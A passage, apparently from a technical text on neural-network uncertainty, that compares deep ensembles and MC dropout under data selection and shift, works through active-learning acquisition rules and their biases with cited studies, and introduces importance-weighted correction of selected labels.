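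The same team obtained a milder result on New York taxi trips. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predicted log trip duration was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. An ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a spread of 0.0083, close to the procedural part and about 64% of the total. Its spread was below the total at between 70% and 80% of the test points. MC dropout's average spread was closer to the total, at 0.0106. These figures exclude bias, because measuring it would require knowing the true average duration of each kind of trip.

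Neither experiment deliberately shifted the test population, although the taxi test trips came from later months than the training trips. The failure in the oscillating region can therefore occur without a shift. A shift towards that region would give its errors more weight in the overall error. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the spread as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. This is a sensible default for ensembles, but the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result shows that the bound is not guaranteed for every method.

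### Gaps between sampled regions

Selection often leaves a gap between two well-sampled regions. A clinic might test children and people over 60 but nobody in between. Ideally the spread would be larger in the gap than on either side.

For one common type of network, MC dropout cannot produce this pattern. In 2020 Foong, Burt and colleagues proved, in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, that the dropout variance of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is a convex function of the input. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. With dropout on the hidden units, the prediction is

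g(x) = b + Σ wᵢ zᵢ max(0, aᵢx + cᵢ),

where each zᵢ is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Only the zᵢ are random, so the variance is

Var(g(x)) = p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ² max(0, aᵢx + cᵢ)².

Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a point and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex. With several input variables, the same holds along any straight line through the input space.

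The dropout variance is a convex function of the input, so its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. If the variance is 0.04 at x = −1 and 0.09 at x = 1, it can be at most 0.065 at x = 0. The spread in a gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the spreads on the two sides. This holds for any weights, so neither longer training nor a different dropout rate can change it. The result applies to the variance of the predicted mean. A separate noise output could still rise in the gap, though there would be no labels there to train it to do so.

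The proof does not extend to networks with two or more hidden layers, because later layers can combine the random outputs of earlier ones into a variance that rises and falls again. Foong and colleagues show that, with suitable weights and dropout distributions, deeper networks can simultaneously approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function as closely as we like. Training may not find such weights, however, and in their experiments deeper networks could still fail in similar ways. Dropout training minimises the loss at the labelled points, and a larger variance in the gap does not reduce that loss.

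Deep ensembles have no such restriction, even with one hidden layer. Suppose the training data lie only near x = 0, where outcomes are close to 0, and near x = 10, where they are close to 1. One network may join the two clusters with a straight line and predict 0.5 at x = 5. Another may stay flat until x = 7 and then rise, predicting 0 at x = 5. Both fit the data equally well, and the random starting weights help determine which solution training reaches. Their predictions differ only in the gap between the clusters, where we want the ensemble's spread to be large.

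But the members still have the same architecture, training algorithm, weight penalty and labelled cases, which tend to produce similar, fairly smooth curves between the clusters. Suppose the true curve has a narrow peak of height 3 at x = 5, as it might if a machine part resonates at a certain frequency. The labelled cases give no evidence of the peak, so the members don't predict it. Their two predictions at x = 5 have a standard deviation of 0.25, but their average, also 0.25, is wrong by 2.75. The spread measures the differences among the curves this training procedure tends to produce, which may vary much less than all the curves consistent with the data.

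Both methods are better at detecting shifts beyond the outermost labelled cases than gaps between them. Far enough out in any direction, each ReLU unit stays either on or off, so a network's prediction continues as a straight line. If the ensemble members' lines have different slopes, the variance between them eventually grows with the square of the distance. A convex dropout variance can also rise outward without limit. A test that removes the extremes of the data is therefore easier than one that removes the middle, and a good result on it is little evidence that a method can detect gaps. Estimating from the inputs how likely a case is to have been labelled, as in the check for unlabelled regions, is a direct way to look for gaps and does not depend on the networks disagreeing.

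### Ensembles and dropout compared

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared several uncertainty methods on shifted data, and their study helped establish the view that ensembles are the safer choice. Blørstad and colleagues summarise this and a later study as finding that deep ensembles usually outperform MC dropout on unfamiliar data. More recent results vary more, partly because the studies test different things and some of their test sets were hardly shifted.

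Blørstad and colleagues compared deep ensembles and dropout with BatchEnsemble, which needs less computation because its members share most of their weights and differ only in small vectors that rescale each layer's inputs and outputs. They created a shift in the Californian house-price data by moving every case in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either of the two most influential numerical inputs into the test set. If the two inputs are independent, about half of the test set lies outside the range of the training data. The errors below are root mean squared errors, with prices scaled from 0 to 1.

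| Method | Error, ordinary test | Error, shifted test | Spread, ordinary test | Spread, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.386 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| MC dropout | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.013 | 0.176 |

All three spreads rose sharply, so each method gave a warning. The ensembles also predicted much better than dropout under the shift, and their uncertainties ranked cases from easy to hard more accurately. But the deep ensemble's uncertainty was too large. Its total variance averaged 0.417, which corresponds to a 90% interval of about ± 1.06, wider on each side than the whole range of prices. A few extreme cases may account for much of that average. Dropout's total variance of 0.226 was closer to its squared error of about 0.29. A single network, which has no spread, had the best calibration scores on the shifted test.

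Applying the same procedure to a small data set on diabetes progression barely changed the errors or the spreads, so removing the extremes does not always create a harmful shift. All these tests moved the population outward, where even a convex dropout variance can rise. None left a gap in the middle of the training data.

Khalil, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian and Evidential Uncertainty Quantification for Improved Bioactivity Modeling*, predicted how strongly molecules act on proteins, measured in the laboratory as xC50 (the concentration that produces half of the maximum effect) or Kx (which describes binding strength). They used an ensemble of 100 networks and 100 dropout passes. In one version of the test, families of molecules with similar core structures appeared in the same proportions in the training and test sets. In the other, whole families appeared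 only in the test set, so the test population was shifted.

The miscalibration area in the next table is the average gap between stated and observed coverage. The rejection score measures the error that remains as the user discards the most uncertain predictions. Lower is better for both, and discarding molecules at random gives a rejection score of about 0.95.

| Measurement and test set | Miscalibration, ensemble | Miscalibration, dropout | Rejection score, ensemble | Rejection score, dropout |
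|---|---|---|---|---|
| xC50, familiar families | 0.129 | 0.026 | 0.825 | 0.920 |
| xC50, new families | 0.031 | 0.085 | 0.836 | 0.938 |
| Kx, familiar families | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.607 | 0.679 |
| Kx, new families | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.842 | 0.851 |

Dropout was better calibrated on familiar families and the ensemble on new ones, although for Kx the difference on new families is smaller than the variation between repeated dropout runs. Khalil and colleagues calculated the calibration scores from the aleatoric part alone, so the scores assess only the predicted noise and are not evidence that the ensemble's spread works better under shift. For xC50 on familiar families, the ensemble predicted noise with a typical standard deviation of 0.47 when its typical error was 0.73, and dropout predicted 0.67 for an error of 0.76.

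The rejection scores include the spread because they use the total uncertainty. The ensemble scored better in all four tests, but its lead almost disappeared for Kx on new families, where both methods' errors rose from about 0.6 to 1.1. Training the ensemble took an average of 111 hours of GPU time per run, compared with 2.5 hours for dropout.

In Chavare's crash study, dropout's bands covered far more outcomes than the ensemble's, and much of the coverage the ensemble did achieve came from one badly trained network. Nine of the ten ensemble members had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, while the tenth had an error of 6.69%. On two of the five test simulations, the tenth network's predictions were still close to the others', so the bands were under 4 mm wide and coverage was 5% and 6%. On the other three, its predictions differed more, which widened the bands to between 10 and 11 mm and raised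 coverage to between 65% and 67%.

Chavare did not deliberately shift the test population. However, the stated range for the thickness of one steel part is 1.4 to 2.6 mm, and three of the five test simulations have listed thicknesses of 2.62, 2.77 and 2.79 mm. The bands were wider in these same three simulations. The tenth network may have disagreed more because these designs lay slightly outside the range, but three simulations are too few to establish this. The two lowest coverages occurred inside the range, so a shift in thickness cannot explain them. Chavare attributes them to a bias that the members shared.

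Dropout's bands contained the truth mainly because they were wide on every test simulation, between 12.6 and 15.3 mm. Their width followed the errors only loosely. The simulation with the smallest error, 3.35%, had a wider band than one with an error of 4.86%. Such bands are useful to a cautious engineer, but they do not identify the designs on which the network is unreliable.

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, tested dropout on cough detection by applying 20 dropout passes to an existing classifier on 12,161 recordings of coughs, breathing and speech. The average entropy was higher for correct predictions (0.571) than for wrong ones (0.451). Keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest entropy therefore reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, whereas a useful uncertainty measure would have raised it.

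These figures are for total uncertainty. The epistemic part, which corresponds to the spread, was close to zero for both right and wrong predictions. Many of the errors were confident false alarms, for example on people counting aloud or saying single letters, and the dropout passes agreed on them. Part of the reversal may come from the decision rule. The classifier reported a cough only if the predicted probability was above 0.7, so it counted an uncertain score of 0.6 as "no cough", which was usually correct because only about 22% of the recordings were coughs.

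Solkhan and colleagues did not test an ensemble, and they do not describe the classifier's original training data, so the degree of shift is unknown. They did measure how far the network's internal features for each recording lay from those of correctly detected coughs. In about 86% of random pairs of a false alarm and a true detection, the false alarm had the larger distance. The network's features therefore contained information about the errors that the spread did not reflect.

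### Forcing the members to disagree

If ensemble members agree too readily away from the labels, one possible remedy is to train them to disagree there. Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, tried this on data with simulated selection. They attached five simple linear classifiers to the features of one network. The training loss for these classifiers was

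average error on labelled cases + γ × average agreement on unlabelled cases,

where γ sets the strength of the push towards disagreement. The classifiers must fit the labels but gain from differing wherever the labels allow it.

Agreement on a case is the average of Σ pᵢqᵢ over all pairs of classifiers, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class i. It is 1 if all five classifiers are certain of the same class. If four are certain of one class and the fifth is certain of another, 6 of the 10 pairs agree and the value is 0.6. If all five give the same two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the value is 0.5, so a low value can reflect either disagreement or shared doubt.

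The push needs a limit because the classifiers could otherwise move apart indefinitely in directions where the labelled data do not vary, without making any errors on the labels. A theoretical analysis of a simplified two-class version therefore requires the penalty on large weights to be strong enough relative to γ, which guarantees a unique solution.

Odonnat and colleagues used the agreement score for self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled cases it is most confident about and then trains on those labels as if they were real. They simulated selection by making cases far from the centre of their class more likely to be labelled. The measure of distance differed between classes, so selection depended partly on the outcome. On 13 data sets, they compared the agreement score with the ordinary class probabilities of a single classifier.

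Some of the largest gains were on a data set of mushrooms, with 80 labels for 6,093 training cases. A network trained only on the labels was 69.5% accurate. Self-training on every prediction with an ordinary probability above 0.8 reduced accuracy to 59.5%, while applying the same threshold to the agreement score gave 71.4%. Another rule for choosing the cases gave 63.0% with ordinary probabilities and 77.6% with agreement. Results varied by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points between random seeds. Agreement improved accuracy on 11 of the 13 data sets with two of the three selection rules and on 8 with the simple threshold. On a data set of dried beans, it reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 61.6% with that threshold.

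Forced disagreement also improved calibration. Without it (γ = 0), the agreement score and the ordinary probabilities had similar calibration errors. With any positive γ, the agreement score had the smaller error, both with random labelling and under the simulated selection. When labelling was random, self-training with agreement performed about as well as with ordinary probabilities, so the extra diversity did little harm.

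The method requires inputs from the unlabelled population and a choice of γ. The five classifiers share one set of features, so they cannot disagree about information the network has discarded. They must also fit the labels they are given, so in the loan officer example they would all learn the inflated repayment rate.

### Which comparisons carry over to other tasks

The spread has no bias term because of how it is calculated, so this is true for both methods and every data set. The convexity result applies to every dropout network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, but in deeper networks the behaviour in a gap depends on training and needs to be tested.

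The most consistent experimental finding is that deep ensembles separated easy cases from hard ones better than dropout did, both on the shifted Californian prices and in all four molecular tests. This is reasonable evidence for preferring an ensemble for choosing which doubtful cases to send to a human or a laboratory. However, the evidence comes only from tabular and molecular data, and the near tie on the hardest molecular test suggests that the advantage can vanish when both methods predict poorly.

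Whether dropout or an ensemble gives intervals that cover more outcomes depends on the task. Dropout covered more in the crash study, where nine ensemble members had trained to nearly the same solution. On the shifted house prices, the ensemble's intervals were far too wide. The dropout rate, the quality of the noise estimate and the direction of the shift all affect the result. None of these comparisons used labels selected by an institution or an acquisition rule, so they do not show which method to trust on such data.

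An analyst with some representative outcomes from the selected-against region can test for bias there by comparing the average squared error with the average total predicted variance. In the worked example, the squared error would average about 0.89 and the predicted variance 0.26. This gap would reveal the bias even though the spread contributes only 0.01 to the predicted variance.

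## Collecting labels with the model's own uncertainty

Active learning often uses the spread first to choose which cases to label. After the networks have trained on those labels, users read the new spread as the uncertainty of the predictions. An error that the spread does not reflect can persist through both steps, because the algorithm does not request the labels that would reveal it.

Each round's labels train the networks used to choose which examples to label next. The labelled set in round 20 therefore depends on how the networks from all 19 earlier rounds scored the pool.

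### What each acquisition rule over-samples

For classification, the entropy rule picks the cases whose averaged prediction has the highest entropy. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) picks those with the highest mutual information, the measure of spread for class probabilities. The variation ratio is 1 − f/K, where f of the K members vote for the most popular class. *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification* (Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, 2018) uses it for its main comparisons. For a numerical outcome, the usual score is the spread itself.

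The table applies the three classification rules to four cases, using an ensemble of five members and two classes.

| Case | Members' probabilities for class 1 | Entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 from all five | 0.688 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 from three, 0.05 from two | 0.677 | 0.478 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.55 from three, 0.45 from two | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.98 from all five | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

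The entropy rule ranks C first and A second, just ahead of B, and over-samples ambiguous cases. If A is a blurred scan on which experts would split 55 to 45, another label for it teaches the networks little. BALD scores B far above A and C, and over-samples cases unlike the labelled ones. These cases can include outliers and corrupted files that are rare in the target population. The variation ratio gives B and C the same score, although the members barely differ on C, so it over-samples cases near the class boundary. With a numerical outcome, the spread tends to be largest beyond the outermost labelled cases, so selecting by spread over-samples extreme inputs.

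Selecting the highest-scoring cases in one batch can also waste labels. If one scan scores highly, nearly identical scans will too, and labeling ten such scans may add little more information than labeling one. Batch versions of these rules lower a case's score if it overlaps with others already in the batch.

Case D gets the lowest score, or ties for it, under every rule. The low score is correct if the true probability of class 1 is about 0.98. If it is 0.20, D is the case that most needs a label.

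### How a shared mistake stays unlabelled

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 cases with numerical outcomes. In a region containing 100 of them, the ensemble's average prediction is wrong by 0.8, but the members' predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Elsewhere the standard deviation is at least 0.2. In each of 20 rounds, the rule requests labels for the ten unlabelled cases with the largest standard deviation. It will choose only cases outside the region as long as at least ten of them have a standard deviation above 0.1. Even if all 200 labels go to those 900 cases, 700 remain unlabelled, so the budget will probably run out before any case in the region is labelled.

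The region would get labels if training on other cases made the members disagree there, or if the spread everywhere else fell below 0.1. Neither condition depends on the error of 0.8, because the score does not include error. In the oscillating regression problem of Jiménez and colleagues, the ensemble's spread was low where its fit was worst, so this rule would have collected labels elsewhere.

The loop's records would look reassuring because the spread over the pool would fall from round to round. Errors on newly labelled cases would also fall, since none of those cases come from the region. A stopping rule based on the spread could therefore end the loop early. Selection still depends only on observables, but the region's cases had no chance of being chosen, so reweighting the labelled cases later cannot make up for their absence.

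### Image experiments from 2018 and later

Beluch and colleagues tested several versions of the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started with 500 labelled images and added 2,000 per round. An ensemble of five networks and a single network with 25 dropout passes both used the variation ratio, while an ordinary single network used entropy. The table gives the number of labelled images each version needed to reach 85% accuracy.

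| Method | Selected images | Random images | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 7,053 | 9,613 | 27% |
| MC dropout | 9,888 | 13,248 | 25% |
| Single network | 9,959 | 13,300 | 25% |

The ensemble needed the fewest labels, but selecting images by uncertainty reduced the number each method needed by about a quarter. An ensemble trained on random images needed slightly fewer labels than dropout trained on selected images. Much of the ensemble's advantage therefore came from being a more accurate classifier, regardless of how the images were chosen.

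A second experiment with a smaller network suggests that the ensemble also chose better images. Beluch and colleagues found that a dropout network trained on the ensemble's selections was almost as accurate as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on dropout's selections was hardly better than dropout. They traced part of the difference to the random initial weights, since active learning performed clearly worse when all five members started from the same weights. Giving the members the training images in the same order made almost no difference. Shrinking each of the five networks to the average number of units active in a dropout pass also removed most of the advantage.

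Ensembles were also better calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. After training on the first 500 images, it was 0.090 for the ensemble, 0.269 for dropout and 0.377 for the single network. Three rounds later, with 6,500 images, the scores were 0.025, 0.050 and 0.132, so the gap between the ensemble and dropout had narrowed from 0.179 to 0.025. The first 500 images were a random sample with equal numbers from each class, so active selection cannot explain the ensemble's advantage at that point.

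In *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, Pop and Fulop (2018) examined which images dropout selects. They started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits and added ten at a time up to 1,000, using 100 dropout passes to score the pool. All ten digits are about equally common in the pool, but the selected sets contained far more of some than of others. The imbalance was greatest among the first 100 labels.

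Pop and Fulop tested whether the over-represented digits were simply harder to recognise. They trained a network on all 60,000 available images and ranked the test images by its uncertainty. The over-represented digits were not the most uncertain, and the networks from the end of the loop did not classify them any better. Dropout networks were also confident in large areas of a two-dimensional map of possible images where there was no training data. Pop and Fulop attribute this to a single dropout network covering only a small part of the range of networks that fit the data.

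Their remedy was to run dropout on three networks with different random starts. This gave a Brier score of 0.0244, compared with 0.0297 for an ensemble of three ordinary networks. Both are ensembles, so the scores show a small gain from adding dropout to an ensemble and do not measure the overconfidence of a single dropout network. The evidence for that overconfidence is mainly visual.

An uneven training set can also be useful. Beluch and colleagues used their ensemble to choose which images to label from a collection of retinal photographs, about 19% of which showed diabetic eye disease that needed referral. After four rounds, the 21,000 labelled images included 74.7% of all the diseased images available, compared with 30.6% under random selection. About 47% of the labelled images therefore showed disease. The resulting classifier ranked a diseased image above a healthy one 98.3% of the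 time, compared with 96.5% for random selection. Its probabilities need a separate check, because a good ranking does not guarantee that they are right for a clinic where 19% of images show disease.

Later results on handwritten digits are also more favourable to active selection. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, measured calibration error throughout the loop. The final error was 0.031 with BALD and 0.058 with random selection. Dropout-driven selection risks lopsided choices, but these do not always leave the final model worse calibrated.

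### Materials and molecules beyond the training data

In these image experiments, the pool and the test set came from the same source. Scientists often use active learning for the harder task of extending a model to cases unlike its training data. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, tested this with a database of crystals whose properties had been calculated from quantum mechanics. They removed all 1,087 compounds containing fluorine, trained on 56,438 of the others, and then predicted the fluorine compounds. They did the same with 817 iron compounds, which served as a control because earlier work had shown that this type of network fails on unseen fluorine compounds but not on unseen iron compounds.

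The networks predicted formation energy (the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its elements) and the band gap (which determines how a material conducts electricity). The table gives average absolute errors for single networks.

| Outcome | Element left out | Error on familiar compounds | Error on compounds with that element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy (eV/atom) | Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
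| Formation energy (eV/atom) | Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Band gap (eV) | Fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 |
| Band gap (eV) | Iron | 0.155 | 0.171 |

The formation-energy error rose thirtyfold for fluorine but less than doubled for iron. Assigning every fluorine compound the group's average energy would have given a smaller squared error than the actual predictions did.

Dale and colleagues estimated uncertainty by training five networks from different random starts and taking the standard deviation of their predictions. They also built an ensemble that took less compute by perturbing the weights of one trained network. Uncertainty was higher for fluorine compounds than for compounds like those in the training data, but the error bars from the five networks were still too small to include the true energies.

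They then tried to correct the error bars using only familiar compounds. A linear method replaced each standard deviation σ with aσ + b, where a and b were fitted to the errors on familiar test compounds. If b is small, this correction can be right for both familiar and fluorine compounds only if σ grows by the same factor as the error, which was about 30 for fluorine. A second method adjusted σ with a small neural network. How well a method calibrated familiar compounds was a poor guide to how well it calibrated compounds containing the held-out element. For formation energy with fluorine held out, the neural network brought the calibration error on familiar compounds close to zero, but the linear method transferred slightly better to the fluorine compounds. For band gaps, the linear method failed on familiar compounds, whose errors did not follow a normal distribution, yet it improved calibration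 on the held-out ones.

For the selection experiment, Dale and colleagues reserved a fifth of the held-out compounds for testing and used the rest as a pool. They added 5% to 100% of the pool to the training data, starting with the most uncertain compounds, and compared the results with choosing compounds at random over five repetitions. For the formation energies of fluorine compounds, random choice was at least as good as selection by uncertainty until a fifth of the pool had been added. The ensemble of perturbed networks did not beat random choice until about half had been added. For iron, the five-network ensemble was slightly better than random choice throughout, but by less than the variation between repetitions.

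The band-gap results were similar. No uncertainty estimate beat random choice for fluorine, and for iron the ensemble's average advantage was again within the error bars. Random forests and boosted trees, which are not neural networks, also gained nothing from selecting by uncertainty in the formation-energy tests, so the problem is not limited to one network design.

Calibration was unlikely to improve selection much. Replacing σ with aσ + b, where a is positive, does not change the order of the compounds, so the rule picks the same ones. The neural-network adjustment can change the order, but it did not clearly improve selection either.

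The pool in these tests contained only compounds with the missing element, so the rule had to rank fluorine compounds against each other, not pick them out from familiar ones. Since uncertainty was higher for fluorine compounds, the rule might have done better in a mixed pool. Having some fluorine compounds in the training data also seems to have mattered more than which ones were chosen. The formation-energy error was 1.091 eV/atom when the training data contained no fluorine, compared with about 0.3 eV/atom at the start of the experiment's learning curves.

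Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, studied networks that replace slow quantum calculations in simulations by predicting the forces between atoms. They trained ensembles of eight networks and tested them on conditions outside the training data. The aluminium networks, for example, learned from simulations at up to 1,000 kelvin and were tested at up to 1,500. The calculated forces contain essentially no noise, so the spread of the ensemble's predictions alone should match the error. If the errors were normally distributed and the uncertainty estimates well calibrated, 90% of the errors would be smaller than 1.645 times the ensemble's standard deviation.

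| System | Standard deviations needed to cover 90% of errors | Errors among high-spread cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | Barely larger than average |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | Clearly larger |
| Benzene molecule | 1.4 | Somewhat larger |

For aluminium and water, the errors were typically about ten times the spread. Selecting aluminium configurations by spread would have given nearly the same mix of errors as choosing at random, and Kahle and Zipoli recommend random choice there because it is simpler and needs less computation. For water and benzene, a high spread did make a large error more likely, although many high-spread cases had small errors. Kahle and Zipoli compared the errors of the selected cases but did not retrain the networks on them, so this is indirect evidence about the full loop of selection and retraining.

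The size of the spread and its ranking of cases are separate properties. For water, the spread was far too small but still useful for choosing labels, while for benzene its size was about right but its ranking was only moderately useful. A user who wants to select cases should test the ranking, for instance by checking whether the most uncertain tenth of a validation set has larger errors than the rest.

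Kahle and Zipoli also showed why the members agreed too much. They trained eight small networks on the energies of a pair of atoms at ten distances. Beyond the range of those distances, all eight curves departed from the true energy in much the same way. Mixing activation functions (the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output) within each network made the curves differ more at long distances, but they still shared a bias at short distances.

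Larger ensembles have not solved the problem. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built 100-member ensembles for carbon using dropout, different random starts, resampled data and snapshots from a single training run. When they stretched a simulated diamond crystal, the predicted energy levelled off where the true energy rises, yet the spread of predictions stayed small with all four methods. A map of the atomic environments showed that these crystals lay almost entirely outside the training data, although that data included other diamond configurations. Comparing inputs with the training data could therefore flag these crystals even though the spread of predictions was small. Kurniawan and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which more elaborate uncertainty estimates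 were not consistently better than simple ensembles at finding difficult configurations.

### Selection with exact epistemic uncertainty

These failures could mean that labelling the cases with the most epistemic uncertainty is a bad idea, or only that the spread measures that uncertainty badly. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, tested the idea without relying on the spread. They created artificial images with normalizing flows, generative models that give the exact probability density of any image. With one flow for each class, Bayes' rule yields the true probability p of each class for a given image. If the classifier predicts q, its reducible error on that image is

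Σ p log(p / q),

summed over the classes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as the prediction departs from the truth.

All five members give case D a probability of 0.98. If the true probability is 0.20, the divergence is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.98) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.02), or about 2.6. For case A, where prediction and truth are both 0.55, the divergence is zero. The exact score ranks D far above A because it includes the error that all the members share, whereas mutual information is zero for both.

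Khorasani and colleagues compared this score with entropy and with random choice on artificial versions of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For the same number of labels, accuracy rose 1.6 times as much with the exact score as with entropy. Midway through the experiment, the exact score needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. On an easier set with three kinds of animal, all the methods ended at 97% to 98% accuracy. Selecting by the exact score lowered accuracy on this set at first, because it chose difficult images, but accuracy later recovered.

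Labelling where reducible error is highest therefore works when we can measure that error. Much of the trouble in the materials studies probably comes from estimating it poorly. Beluch and colleagues provide some support for this reading. They found that selecting by dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone did no better than selecting by total uncertainty.

The contrast is inconclusive because the experiments also differ in other ways. The artificial pool and test images came from the same distribution, with no missing region like fluorine. Khorasani and colleagues did not include ensemble disagreement in the comparison, so it does not show how much of the gain an ensemble could achieve. Calculating the exact score also requires the true class probabilities, and anyone who knew those would not need to collect labels. The result is best treated as an upper limit on the possible gain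 from better uncertainty estimates.

### Calibration from round to round

Bui and colleagues found that calibration improved on average as the loop continued, although biased selection might be expected to make it steadily worse. The table gives the calibration error at four points in 100 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and on CIFAR-10. The least-confident rule picks the images whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

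| Data and rule | Round 25 | Round 50 | Round 75 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, random | 0.238 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Clothing, least confident | 0.248 | 0.217 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Clothing, BALD | 0.252 | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.175 |
| Clothing, calibrated rule | 0.225 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.338 | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, least confident | 0.345 | 0.313 | 0.285 | 0.278 |
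| CIFAR-10, BALD | 0.338 | 0.311 | 0.283 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10, calibrated rule | 0.329 | 0.300 | 0.279 | 0.261 |

Calibration error fell under every selection rule. After 25 rounds, the least-confident rule and BALD were no better than random choice, and slightly worse on the clothing pictures, but both were better by the end. The test sets resembled the pool as a whole, so a model could still be badly calibrated in some region without these averages showing it.

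Calibration improved because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already too high, not because the networks became less confident. With BALD on the clothing pictures, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.8% between rounds 25 and 100. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence would have risen from about 97% to 98% over the same rounds.

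Bui and colleagues proposed the calibrated rule. For each unlabelled image, it compares predictions with true labels on the labelled images that have similar predicted probabilities. It then selects the images with the largest estimated gap for labelling, breaking ties in favour of lower confidence. This can find overconfident predictions that a spread-based rule would not select. It can still miss a confident mistake in a region without labels, because the labelled images with similar predictions may come from regions where such predictions are correct.

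How the user updates the model between rounds matters too. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026) ran 25 rounds of entropy selection on six text-classification tasks with three language models, increasing the number of labels from 200 to 1,000. Each round, they either retrained from the original weights or continued training the previous round's model. They measured negative log-likelihood, the average of −log of the probability the model gave to the correct class. Lower values are better.

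Continued training and retraining produced average classification scores within one percentage point of each other. Continued training took 33% to 41% less time, but its final negative log-likelihood was 44% to 47% higher. Retraining was consistently better on this measure from about the fifth round, and the gap widened in the late rounds. Omar and colleagues attribute the gap to overconfidence that the model carries over from earlier rounds. Retraining until accuracy stabilised and then switching to continued training reduced the difference in final negative log-likelihood to between 18% and 28%.

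In an active learning loop, the model's overconfident probabilities are also used to rank the next candidates for labelling. Omar and colleagues leave open whether this makes the selected texts less useful. The switching schedule chose mostly different texts from full retraining and gave less reliable probabilities, but it reached similar classification scores. Retraining from the original weights each round is therefore the better choice for a user who needs reliable probabilities and has enough computing power.

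### Setting up the loop

The most important precaution to have in place before the first query is to choose part of every batch at random. In the example of the 1,000-case pool, suppose one of the ten queries in each round is drawn at random from the unlabelled cases. Over 20 rounds, the chance that at least one random draw lands in the wrongly predicted region, which holds a tenth of the pool, is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This uses 10% of the labelling budget, and the results of Dale and colleagues suggest that random labels may be as useful as selected ones when the model is far from its training data.

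Random draws are less likely to reach small regions. If the region held only 1% of the pool, the chance would be about 18%. When a small group matters, such as patients with a rare condition, it is safer to reserve some queries for it in each round.

The second precaution is to record each case's probability of selection when the choice is made. In the first round of the example, the nine cases with the highest scores have a probability of 1, and each of the other 991 has a probability of 1/991. These probabilities are needed for later corrections by importance weighting. They are hard to reconstruct because they depend on the networks of that round, so the log should also include the model version, the scores and whether each query was random.

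The analyst also needs to keep the inputs of the cases that were never selected, because nobody can tell how the labelled set differs from the population without them. After every few rounds, the analyst can divide this rejected pool into regions and compare each region's share of the pool with its share of the labels. A region with 10% of the pool and none of the first 100 labels should get the next few queries, even if the spread of predictions there is small.

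## Reweighting the selected data

An analyst can correct the average loss for how the acquisition rule chose cases if the selection probabilities were logged. Suppose a pool holds 900 easy cases, on which a model's average loss is 0.1, and 100 hard ones, on which it is 1. The average loss over the pool is 0.19. If the rule selects 50 easy and 50 hard cases for labelling, the average loss on the labelled set is 0.55, almost three times the pool average.

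Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection removes the error. An easy case had a 1 in 18 chance of selection (50 in 900), and a hard one had a 1 in 2 chance. With weights of 18 and 2, the total loss is 50 × 18 × 0.1 + 50 × 2 × 1 = 190, and dividing by the 1,000 cases gives 0.19.

More generally, let ℓᵢ be the loss on case i and qᵢ its chance of being the next pick from N cases. The expected loss of that pick differs from the pool average by

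Σ (qᵢ − 1/N) ℓᵢ.

This is positive when the rule favours cases with high losses, as most acquisition rules are designed to do. It can be negative when ensemble members share a mistake, because a rule based on their spread then avoids the region with the largest errors, and the average loss on the selected cases is too low.

### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2009, built this correction into the labelling process. Cases arrive one at a time. For case t, the algorithm calculates a probability pₜ from the inputs and the earlier labels, and then decides at random, with that probability, whether to request the label. Each labelled case gets a weight of 1/pₜ. After T cases, the estimated loss of a model h is

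(1/T) Σ (Qₜ / pₜ) ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

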